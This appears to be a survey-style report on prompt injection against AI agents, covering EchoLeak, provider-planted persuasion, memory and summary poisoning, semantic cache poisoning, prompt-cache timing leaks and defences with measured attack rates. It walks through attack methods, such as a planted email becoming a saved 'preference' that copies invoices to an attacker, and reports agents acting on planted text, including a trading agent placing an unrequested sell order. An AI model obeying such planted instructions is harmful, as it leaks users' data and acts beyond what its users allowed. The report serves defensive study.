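Each defence in EchoLeak worked on the cases its designers had in mind. The classifier looked for text addressed to an AI, the output filter for the usual form of a link, and the browser policy for unfamiliar domains. None checked whether an email from outside the company was influencing what Copilot did with internal data. Ravia calls such influence an "LLM scope violation" and considers it the core of the attack. Aim sells a product to detect these violations, but the argument doesn't depend on that product.

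Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. It found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. Ravia says no setting available at the time could have prevented the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has reportedly since added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some cases, though answers may then leave out something useful.

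*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. It also describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. A hidden instruction in a Gmail message could make the tool collect data from the inbox and visit an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so a company watching its own network might not have seen it.

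Email remains a difficult channel because an assistant has to read messages from strangers to be useful. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

### When a service provider plants the text

The attacker can also be a business that the agent has good reason to consult. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studies proactive agents, which offer suggestions without waiting for a request. Such an agent might compare three products for its user and read what each provider has published. The agent has information about the user, while the provider has none.

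In the study, a provider could write only the text attached to its own product. It could not change the product's factual record or see the user's data. In that text, the provider planted general instructions to keep the product at the centre of the comparison, connect it to the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. The same text worked for any user because the agent filled in the personal details.

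Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the agent and six model setups, one of them also GPT-5, to play the users. They ran 144 invented cases for each combination in three test environments and counted how often the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's product.

| Environment | Chosen with neutral text | Chosen with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
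| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

In PARE, with GPT-5 in both roles, an instruction to promote the product raised the product's rate from 11.8 to 43.8 percent. Adding an instruction to connect the product to the user's own needs had the largest effect, raising the rate to 79.9 percent. When only offers of help were added to the first instruction, the rate fell to 34.0 percent, although the agent recommended the product in nearly every case.

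Wang and colleagues also retested some of these proposals on simulated users, in shorter and longer versions. An ordinary promotional proposal persuaded 55.8 percent of them, and a version more than twice as long persuaded only 60.5 percent. A shorter proposal that correctly matched the product to the user persuaded 90.7 percent. Users rejected every proposal that cited the wrong requirements.

Another test used conversations of up to five exchanges about topics such as joining an event or taking on unpaid work. The agent supported the provider's goal in 23 of 25 cases with planted text, compared with eight without it. The simulated user fully agreed in six cases with planted text, compared with two without it.

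These results come from simulated users, and real people may be harder or easier to persuade. The products also always met the user's basic requirements. When a product was worse and more expensive than its rivals, the simulated users chose it less often, but they still sometimes chose it.

The attack is hard to stop because the final action is allowed. The agent uses data it has permission to read, and the product's claimed features can all be true. The user also approves the choice, but a confirmation prompt offers little protection when the agent has already argued for that choice. An owner could test for this influence by having the agent repeat the comparison using only the factual records, without the providers' own text, and checking whether its recommendation changes.

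## Memory, summaries and caches

An agent can act on a planted sentence weeks after reading it, because harnesses save text from one session and put it back into the context window in another. By then the original web page or email may no longer exist, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything more. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, describes a poisoned memory entry as a backdoor that loads in every session.

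Agents and the services around them keep text in several places:

| Store | Who can influence it | Who reads it later | How long it lasts | Record of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The user, and the author of anything the agent reads | The user's later sessions | Until someone deletes it or it expires | Usually none |
| Summary of a long session | The same people | The rest of the session | Until the next summary, which draws on it | Usually none |
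| Saved copy of a web page | The page's author | Later runs that use the copy | Until the harness downloads the page again | The address, if the harness keeps it |
| Retrieval index | Anyone who can write to the documents it covers | Everyone who searches it | Until the software indexes the document again | Usually the document, but not who wrote each passage |
| Cached tool descriptions | The server's operator | Every step that offers the tools | The period the server states | The server |
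| Answer cache | Anyone who can ask a question | Anyone who asks a similar one | Until the entry expires | Often none |

A saved page or an indexed document keeps its author's wording, so a defender can often trace a suspicious passage to its source. Memory entries and summaries are harder to trace because a model rewrites the text before the harness stores it.

### How a stranger's sentence becomes the agent's own note

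Long-term memory holds notes about a user's preferences, their work and ways of doing tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways an agent can end up writing these notes. Text in the context window may include an instruction to remember something, or the system prompt may include a standing rule to save whatever seems useful. The agent may also save a summary when a session ends or grows too long, and some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. A stranger's text can shape the note in all four cases.

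An example that Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give in *MemoryDojo* shows how the origin disappears. With the steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. An email from a stranger contains a sentence claiming that the user likes outgoing invoices copied to a certain address.
2. The agent reads the email while doing something else. At the end of the session, a model writes notes and saves one that lists this as the user's preference.
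3. The email drops out of the context window, and nothing in the note links back to it.
4. A month later the user asks the agent to send an invoice. The harness finds the note, because it is about invoices, and places it beside the request.
5. The agent sends the attacker a copy, and does so again with every later invoice.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as an unauthorised increase in authority. It points out that the attack can still work after every explicit injection phrase is removed. The finished note need not contain one, so it looks like an ordinary preference to a filter. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), once the system has discarded a retrieved entry's origin, checking the entry's wording cannot recover it.

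Current memory systems normally seem to keep a claim but drop the limits that its source placed on its use. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label with each memory to record its authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed.

### Summaries of long sessions

Agents without a memory feature still rewrite what they have read. When the context window is nearly full, harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mostly replace the old context with a model-written summary of the work so far and continue from it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes this process, which engineers call context compaction.

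*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction Codex uses to generate a handoff summary for another language model. The summary is supposed to cover progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps, but the instruction doesn't call for the source of each item. A stranger's sentence phrased as a user preference can therefore be recorded as one, and the next model receives it as part of the previous model's notes.

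*Compaction Laundering* (2026) traced such planted text in released coding agents from the summary to the agents' later actions. It argues that compaction is harder to guard than long-term memory. A defender can place a check where a memory manager decides what to keep, but a summariser has to process the whole window.

An attacker may be able to influence when compaction happens. Dash and colleagues note that a long enough document can push the session over its limit while the planted text is still in the window. Repeating a claim in several places also helps it get into the summary, because the summariser treats repetition as a sign of importance.

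Compaction can also remove the owner's rules, so the same session can lose a real instruction and gain a false one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which summaries kept an average of 17 percent of the user's constraints. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule that existed only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it.

Some false instructions come from the model itself. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, analysed a widely used summariser and traced 83 percent of failed runs to an action that carried out a specific entry in the summary. Most of those entries were not supported by anything the agent had observed. Min and Chen propose having a second model remove any entry without a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. This should help with invented plans, but it would not stop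 a planted sentence, because its source is in the tool outputs.

### Checked once, used later

A harness usually checks text when it arrives, but the agent may use it much later. If the harness records approval of a web page's address rather than its text, it will treat the next version of the page as approved too. The same can happen when a tool description changes. Conversely, a saved copy can stay the same after its source changes. In the Cline case, an agent that saved the malicious issue early enough would have kept the original title after the attacker changed it.

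An entry can also be harmless when a filter checks it but harmful when the agent uses it. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark, MemPoison, in which filters admitted entries that did damage only when the agent retrieved several together or when a later event triggered them. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Hidden in Memory* that, in products where a separate memory manager writes the notes, the manager runs after the assistant has taken in the hostile text, which is too late for defences that act during the conversation.

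Checking entries again when they are retrieved closes part of this gap. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that screens content before saving it and considers its origin when retrieving it. Without the second step, a planted entry that contains nothing suspicious passes the screen and is then ranked against legitimate entries by similarity alone.

### Experiments on memory poisoning

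Early attacks such as AgentPoison (2024) required direct write access to the agent's memory. With MINJA (2025), an attacker uses only ordinary queries to get the agent to carry out a malicious plan and save it as a record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that MINJA got its records into memory in 98.2 percent of attempts. An attack by an ordinary user matters most where users share a memory.

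In October 2025 Unit 42 demonstrated that an attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory without using the agent themselves. Instructions on a web page changed how an Amazon Bedrock agent summarised its session. The agent stored those instructions in long-term memory, and the harness added them to its prompts in later sessions.

#### Links that ask an assistant to remember

Companies already use memory poisoning for advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt instructs the assistant to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts like this in links sent by email, from 31 companies in finance, health, law and other fields. All were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free software for making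 the buttons was available.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft says that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. The method is hard to defend against because the planted text arrives as the user's message. A harness that recorded the origin of each memory would still label the planted one as coming from the user.

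#### Fabricated memories in assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether a document could make an assistant store a false memory about its user. They paired real documents with 700 attack goals and used one model to write a reusable attack text and another to criticise it. They measured separately whether the assistant saved the memory, whether the system retrieved it in a new conversation, and whether the assistant acted on it.

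When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2 percent. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5 percent. The harness accounted for some of the difference, since GPT-5.5's rate dropped when the researchers gave it the memory setup of Claude or Gemini.

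The system retrieved saved memories for at least 90 percent of requests related to them, but for no more than 18 percent of unrelated requests. For related requests, the six models then took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 percent of agent tasks. With all three stages combined, attacks on agent actions succeeded in 3 to 66 percent of related cases, depending on the model.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public web versions of three assistants. The false memory appeared in 24 cases on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. They chose attacks that had already worked, so these figures show that the problem exists in real products but not how often a new attack would succeed.

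Better system prompts helped unevenly. One set of automatically refined warnings cut the rate for preferences and beliefs on Kimi-K2.6 from 95.0 to 6.2 percent, but an attack adapted to the warnings raised it to 64.6 percent.

#### How memory design changes the risk

Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running the same model on 3,240 test cases. HERMES saved the planted instruction in 66.7 percent of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3 percent. Of the saved instructions, 64.7 percent affected a later session in HERMES, compared with 17.4 percent in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43 percent for HERMES and 5 percent for OpenClaw.

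HERMES saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw, and it loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The test used only one model, gpt-oss-120b, and supplied some of the planted text directly instead of through a tool. The gap between the two designs is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

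Yang and colleagues planted text once, in a tool result during the first session, and tracked it through later sessions with five memory systems. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that followed hidden GitHub comments most often. "Optimised" means that another model revised the text for each memory system after trial runs.

| Memory system | First session saved the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | The same, with optimised text |
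|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Graphiti saved nearly everything but retrieved little of it, because its search returns short facts about relations rather than whole records. Mem0 extracts facts before saving, and that step seems to have removed some of the planted text by accident.

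The planted text also spread. An agent that obeys a planted note may record what it did, creating a second note that supports the first. When the planted text was optimised, 63 percent of A-MEM retrievals that returned planted material included an entry the system had written or changed in a later session.

In most systems the effect faded over time, though in Letta the agent still obeyed the planted text in about 15 percent of tasks more than 30 sessions later. The text had less effect when Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory. In Letta it then had no effect on later tasks. In Memora the agent obeyed it in only 5.3 percent of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2 percent of runs. The other models they tested were also small and fast, so stronger models might obey less often.

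### Caches that reuse answers

Some services save a model's answers and reuse them when another user asks something similar. In this arrangement, called a semantic cache, each entry contains a question *k*, its embedding *E(k)* and the answer. For a new question *q*, the cache returns the stored answer if

cos(*E(k)*, *E(q)*) ≥ τ

where the left side measures the similarity of the two questions and τ is a threshold the operator sets. Nothing in this test concerns the answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, give the example of an entry that asks for the tallest mountain in the Alps and holds the answer "the Matterhorn". Everyone who asks that question gets the wrong mountain.

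To poison the cache, an attacker asks a question that resembles one other people will ask but contains extra text that leads the model to give a harmful answer, which the cache stores. When a later user asks a similar but innocent question, the cache returns the harmful answer without running the model, so training the model to resist planted text does not protect that user.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, automated the attack by adding a string to a malicious prompt, computed to make the prompt's embedding match that of the victim's question. In a test with 50 ordinary questions, an open-source cache returned the attacker's entry 86.9 percent of the time. The rate was 80.6 percent on Amazon's Bedrock service and 88.3 percent on Microsoft's Azure. In a case study with a trading agent, the stored answer contained an order to sell 5,000 shares. When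 another user asked about market news, the cache returned that entry and the agent placed the order from the user's account.

Giving each user a separate cache stops this attack completely, but each cache finds fewer matches, so the operator pays to run the model more often and stores many near-identical answers. Mixing a secret string into every question before computing its embedding is cheaper, but it lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points.

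Zhang, Yao and colleagues check the stored question instead. Their software deletes parts of it and measures whether the remainder is closer to the new question. If so, the deleted part may be the attacker's addition, and a second test checks for signs that it influenced the stored answer. The method blocked 82.0 to 98.2 percent of poisoned entries, rejected 5 percent of valid matches, and added at most about a tenth of a millisecond. *LaCache* (2026) reports that its check on stored answers stopped nearly all attempts at one such attack with little delay. Zhang, Yao and colleagues say a wrong answer worded much like the right one can still pass that check.

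### Prompt caching

Prompt caching, or prefix caching, has a similar name but does not change what the model reads. When two prompts begin with exactly the same tokens, the provider reuses the calculations it made for that beginning and computes only the rest. This suits agents well, since each prompt in the loop starts with a copy of the previous one. An attacker can't use it to plant text, because a prompt that differs by one token no longer matches from that point on. (A few experimental systems reuse calculations for merely similar text, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues attacked one of these successfully too.)

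If users share a prompt cache, one user may be able to learn about another's prompts. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) explains that a prompt whose beginning is in the cache usually gets its first token of output sooner. An attacker can therefore guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess and time the response to check it.

Most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) found that this protection could fail when users reached a provider through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers under its own credentials. OpenRouter's customers all looked like one organisation to the provider. Fahey tested one model each at Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI. With direct access, no account could detect another's prompts. Through OpenRouter's default setup, users shared cached text at all three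 providers. This happened in every Groq request that included caching data, but in only 4.8 percent of OpenAI requests.

Fahey used random test prompts and did not reconstruct anyone's real text, which would take many guesses. Users who supplied their own provider credentials got the separation back but lost some of the gateway's convenience and pricing benefits.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Recording origin

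The harness can label each memory by the channel it came through. In *Utility Under Attack*, text from the user and the system's configuration ranks above tool output, web content and notes from other agents. A program that saves a memory can lower the label but can't raise it above the program's own rank. The label doesn't show whether the memory is true. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) also stores which agent created each entry and every later change, so an investigator can find everything that came from one agent.

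Labels become less useful when a system merges notes. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), a study of six models, found that combining a trusted entry with an untrusted one made the user's statements untrusted too. The agent then asked the user for details it already had. Keeping the entries separate avoids this but leaves more duplicates.

The harness can keep the owner's constraints separate from the text that the model summarises. In tests that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, extracting and pinning the constraints preserved most of them. The harness can also replace old tool results with placeholders instead of summarising them, which worked as well on a set of programming tasks and cost less. This also avoids a step in which the model could restate a stranger's text as its own.

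#### Expiry and approval

An expiry date limits how long a planted entry can do harm, but *Ask, Forget, Repair* found that expiry also removed legitimate facts. Some of those facts would have gone out of date anyway. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which memory that only grew was worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while removing contradicted entries kept the agent accurate.

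A harness can also ask the user to approve each new memory. The request should show the original passage and its source, because the finished note about invoices looks like something the user might well have said. To keep these requests rare, the harness can ask only about notes that affect payments, recipients, permissions or security checks. Dash and colleagues recommend narrower rules about what an agent may save, though the agent then loses some useful knowledge. McKerchar advises security teams to log every write to memory.

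#### Separate stores

Giving each user a separate memory stops one user from poisoning another's. Separating memory by kind of task limits the damage further. When Yang and colleagues mixed office, travel, banking and chat tasks in one memory, text planted for one kind of task affected the others in four of the five systems, though less often. Separating memory by task also keeps an agent from applying what it learned in one kind of task to another. Some designs go further and isolate the agent's working memory within a single task.

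#### Rebuilding after an incident

Deleting the malicious email or the first bad note is not enough if the agent has already written other notes based on it. An owner who knows when the malicious text arrived can restore a copy of the memory from before that date, then add back later entries from trusted sources. The owner needs to do the same for summaries, indexes and cached answers made since then. This loses some legitimate notes and requires dated backups. Removing only the entries that came from the malicious source would lose fewer, but *Ask, Forget, Repair* found that this works only if the agent preserved the record of where the information came from when it wrote its own notes.

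## How well models and detectors resist planted instructions

Once untrusted text is in the context window, the agent's owner depends on the model not to follow instructions planted in it. Developers train models to give some sources' instructions priority over others, and owners can mark untrusted text or run a separate detector for planted instructions. These measures make attacks succeed less often, but nobody has shown that any of them keeps the success rate at zero against a persistent attacker.

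### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024, OpenAI researchers published a training method called the instruction hierarchy, which ranks text from web pages and tools lowest. They trained a model on examples in which a lower-ranked message either agreed or conflicted with a higher-ranked one. If a user asked a shopping assistant to reply in Spanish, the request didn't conflict with the higher-ranked message, so the correct response followed both. If the messages conflicted, the correct response was the one the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction.

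Developers now generate many of these conflicts automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while trying to preserve its ability to do legitimate work. In tests where a user tried to override the system's or developer's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99 percent of the time.

Training of this kind may teach the model something other than what the developer intended. In ordinary data, a passage's style matches its role, because users' messages sound like requests and tool results look like data. A model can therefore do well in training by learning the style and giving little weight to the tags that mark roles. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that this happens, since style mattered far more than tags.

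### Marking untrusted text

An owner who can't retrain the model can still change the prompt. The harness can put delimiters around untrusted text, and these can be random strings so that an attacker can't imitate the closing one. It can also repeat the user's task after the text, which developers call a sandwich, or remind the model not to obey instructions in that text.

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compared these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in tests without tools. The table shows how often the model followed the planted instruction.

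| Method | Mixed tasks | Text classification | Maths tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 17.2% |
| Reminder | 30.9% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Sandwich | 25.5% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Random markers | 15.8% | 2.1% | 26.6% |
| Delimiters | 11.7% | 9.0% | 4.1% |

Random markers did best on classification but made the maths tutor more vulnerable than no defence at all. An owner who had tested only one kind of task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others. As with role markers, their effect depends on how much weight the model gives them.

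### Feeding origin into the model

Zhang and colleagues' own proposal, from September 2026, builds the source of each token into the model's calculations. The harness assigns every token to one of four "rings":

| Ring | Source |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's system prompt |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user, and data the operator trusts |
| 3 | Untrusted outside content |

The main change is to attention, the step in which a model decides how much weight each earlier token gets. A standard model compares a list of numbers for the current position, *q*, with a list for the earlier token, *k*. The new design adds a term that depends only on the two tokens' rings:

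score(*i*, *j*) = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, *r* is a token's ring and *B* is a four-by-four table of values learned in training. Before the training on injections, every entry in the table is zero except the two for a token in ring 1 or 2 attending to one in ring 3, which are a large negative number, −δ. The model exponentiates scores to get weights, so subtracting δ divides a token's weight by *e*^δ before the model rescales the weights to add up to one. If δ were 5, an untrusted token would start with about 1/148 of its former weight.

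The entry for ring 2 stops planted text from influencing the answer indirectly, through a user's message that has absorbed it. The design also adds a learned set of numbers for the ring to each token when it enters the model, and an adjustable multiplier keeps later steps from obscuring those numbers.

The model first trains on 105,000 ordinary examples with ring labels, so that it can relearn normal tasks with the new parts in place. It then trains on 60,200 examples, 40 percent of which contain an injection that the model must ignore to answer correctly.

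#### Results

Zhang and colleagues adapted four open models with between 360 million and 8 billion parameters to be origin-aware. On three kinds of attack that were not in the training data, the adapted models followed at most 0.05 percent of the planted instructions. To measure the architecture's contribution, the researchers also gave the same models the injection training without the architectural changes. On the classification tasks, Mistral-7B followed 17.8 percent of attacks with the training alone, compared with 0.03 percent for the origin-aware version.

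Two other attacks, GCG and NeuExe, used the model's internal weights to search for effective wording over 2,000 steps. GCG succeeded 50.7 percent of the time against the original Llama model, 3.2 percent after ordinary training and 1.4 percent with the new architecture. The corresponding rates for NeuExe were 48.4, 19.7 and 1.6 percent, although the paper's text gives the last figure as 0.9.

When the researchers set the table *B* to zero after training, the defence failed, and Llama followed 72 percent of the attacks on mixed tasks. The protection therefore comes from the reduced attention, and the ring labels alone provide little.

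#### What the design assumes about labels

These results depend on labels that a real harness could rarely provide. To make a training example, Zhang and colleagues planted an instruction in a document, then assigned the instruction to ring 3 and the rest of the document to ring 2, so the labels marked which words were the attack. A harness that downloads a web page can determine only that the whole page came from outside, so it would have to put all of it in ring 3.

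The model would then have trouble using the page at all. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate ring 3 content as strongly as an injection, and they suggest adding finer rings. Their test of general ability could not measure this problem because it used ordinary prompts with no untrusted documents. Suppressing ring 3 would stop the attack on the issue triage agent, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job.

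The design also assumes that attackers can't influence the labels. A harness that assigned labels by channel would have labelled the issue title in Cline's workflow as trusted, because the workflow pasted it into the prompt. A summary that the model wrote after reading a stranger's email would go in ring 1 because the model wrote it. The wording attacks in the study could not move text between rings, but an attacker facing this defence would look for places where the harness itself puts untrusted text in a more trusted ring.

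### Detectors that scan text

An injection classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an attack. The harness blocks or cleans any text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also removes more legitimate text.

Classifiers vary widely in how many attacks they miss. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, PromptGuard missed 53.8 percent of the attacks on classification tasks, PromptSleuth missed 23.6 percent, and DataSentinel missed none. On maths tutoring, they missed 35.0, 4.3 and 2.3 percent respectively. These figures can't be compared directly with the rates for marking, because a model may still ignore an attack that the classifier lets through. They also exclude false alarms, so a classifier could reach a miss rate of zero by flagging every document.

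*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) lists three recurring weaknesses of trained classifiers: unfamiliar wording, false alarms that remove information the task needs, and new subjects or tool formats. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier through unfamiliar wording, because its instructions seemed to be for the employee. A classifier also judges text before anyone knows what the agent will do with it, so it can't tell from the sentence "Send the report to this address" alone whether the instruction is the user's own procedure or a theft.

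### Detectors that ask what caused an action

CausalArmor waits until the agent proposes an action that could do harm, such as running a command, writing a file or sending a message. It then tests whether the user's request or some outside passage led to that action. For each piece of text *X* in the context *C*, it measures how much less likely the action *Y* becomes when *X* is removed:

Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

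Suppose an agent proposes to email a file to an unknown address, and the model gives that action a probability of 0.9. Removing the user's request lowers the probability only to 0.8, so the request scores log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12. Removing one email from the inbox instead lowers it to 0.01, so that email scores log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, which means it explains the action far better than the request does.

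The defence works in four steps:

1. A smaller model computes the scores for the user's request and every tool result in a single batch, then divides them by the action's length.
2. The software flags any tool result that scores higher than the user's request, minus an adjustable margin.
3. Another model rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions and keep facts. It knows the user's request and the proposed action, so it has more to go on than an ordinary filter.
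4. The software blanks out the agent's reasoning since it read the flagged text, and the agent chooses again.

The last step matters because the agent may already have written a plan based on the planted instruction and could follow that plan after the original text is gone.

Kim and colleagues report attack success close to zero on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and DoomArena, with speed and task performance near those of an undefended agent. The defense adds little delay because it cleans text only when a score looks suspicious, and most runs involve no attack.

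Kim and colleagues also prove that the chance of a harmful action is at most *T* × *M* × *e*^−(β+γ), where *T* is the number of steps and *M* is the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when it sees no untrusted text, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text also supports that action. With ten steps and five harmful actions, the limit is 0.2 percent if β + γ is 10, but 34 percent if it is 5. The proof assumes that γ is positive, which means that the cleaning worked, and an attacker would try to make that assumption false.

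#### What attribution leaves out

CausalArmor treats tool descriptions as trusted in its formal setup, along with the system prompt and the owner's policies. It computes no score for them, so it can't identify a poisoned description as the cause of an action. MCPTox showed that such descriptions can misdirect an agent through its legitimate tools. Chu claims more generally that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another.

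The setup also treats searching and reading as harmless by default, although owners can change which actions count as harmless. The Hugging Face flaw in Claude Code leaked data through a web page request, which is this kind of action.

Some legitimate tasks resemble attacks under this test. If a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email, the email should determine the amount and the account, so CausalArmor may flag the payment. The cleaning model then has to select what to remove. A false account number would probably remain because it is not an instruction.

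Removing one passage at a time can also miss a cause. If an attacker sends two emails with the same instruction, either one alone may be enough to make the agent act, so removing just one hardly changes the probability that it acts, and both emails get low scores.

### Results for current models

The next table gives results from 2026 system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. The GPT-6 Astra figures come directly from OpenAI's card. The Decoder reported the Claude Opus 5 figures, and Digital Applied (2026) reported the Claude Fable 5 figures. Each row is a different test, so the last two columns can be compared only within a row.

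| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Success | Earlier model, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests | Within 15 | 8.5% | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | Within 15 | 2.0% | 5.5% (Opus 4.8) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | 2.09% (Opus 4.8) |

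Both Claude models now have successors, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's current rates may differ. Every row shows a large improvement over the earlier model.

The two Astra figures differ because they measure different things. OpenAI's internal test measures the chance that Astra fails on a single query against the kind of attacker it trained with. The other test gave an attacker up to 15 tries, using a fixed set of attacks that people had devised elsewhere. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking agents, supplied the attacks, and nobody revised them in response to Astra's replies.

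The Decoder also reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent trials, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Not all developers have published this kind of evidence. In a comparison of the documents available in June 2026, VentureBeat found no injection test for Google's Gemini 3.x models and only one score against known attacks for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That comparison predates Gemini 4 and GPT-6.

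#### Attackers who can adapt

A defence can look strong because it was tested only against attacks its designers already knew about. When researchers have written attacks against a specific published defence, success rates have often risen far above those first reported. In the memory experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, an attack adapted to their warnings undid most of the protection.

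Public contests let many people adapt their attacks at the same time. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a contest in which participants broke all 50 agents they attacked and produced 60,000 policy violations, about one in every 25 chats. Those agents ran on older models, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones. Zou's broader criticism that static tests give a false sense of security still applies to every fixed set of attacks.

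An attacker can also develop an attack on one model and use it against another. Gray Swan took 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on 13 models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

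1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At the 0.21 percent success rate that OpenAI measured for Astra, 100 attempts would give about a 19 percent chance, and an attacker would need about 330 for a 50 percent chance. Posting an issue or sending an email costs almost nothing, so hundreds of attempts are realistic unless someone notices and blocks the sender.

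Treating repeated attacks as independent can overestimate or underestimate the chance that at least one succeeds. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 79 percent by the eighth.

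The likely reason is that some tasks were much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one kept failing. In an extreme case, an attack might always work on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 1 percent, but repeating the attack 100 times on a random task doesn't raise the chance of success above 1 percent. An attacker who knows which task is vulnerable would succeed on the first attempt.

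Each failure can show an attacker what to change, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Many agents also run the same model in the same harness, so wording that works on one will probably work on others, and the number of victims can jump from none to thousands.

How well a model resists planted instructions depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. In the same tests, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. An owner can't assume that a model will do as well in other kinds of work.

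### Whether a low rate is enough

An owner could reasonably argue that models are now good enough for many jobs. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate fell by more than two thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and most of the models in the replay of hidden GitHub comments followed none of them. Companies also let people read email even though people fall for fraudulent messages. Strict defences have drawbacks too, since checks that run all the time slow the agent down and block useful work, a problem Kim and colleagues call the over-defence dilemma. Some products already rely heavily on models and detectors for protection. In a September post, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was placing "a great deal of faith" in auto mode against prompt injection and had recently made it the default.

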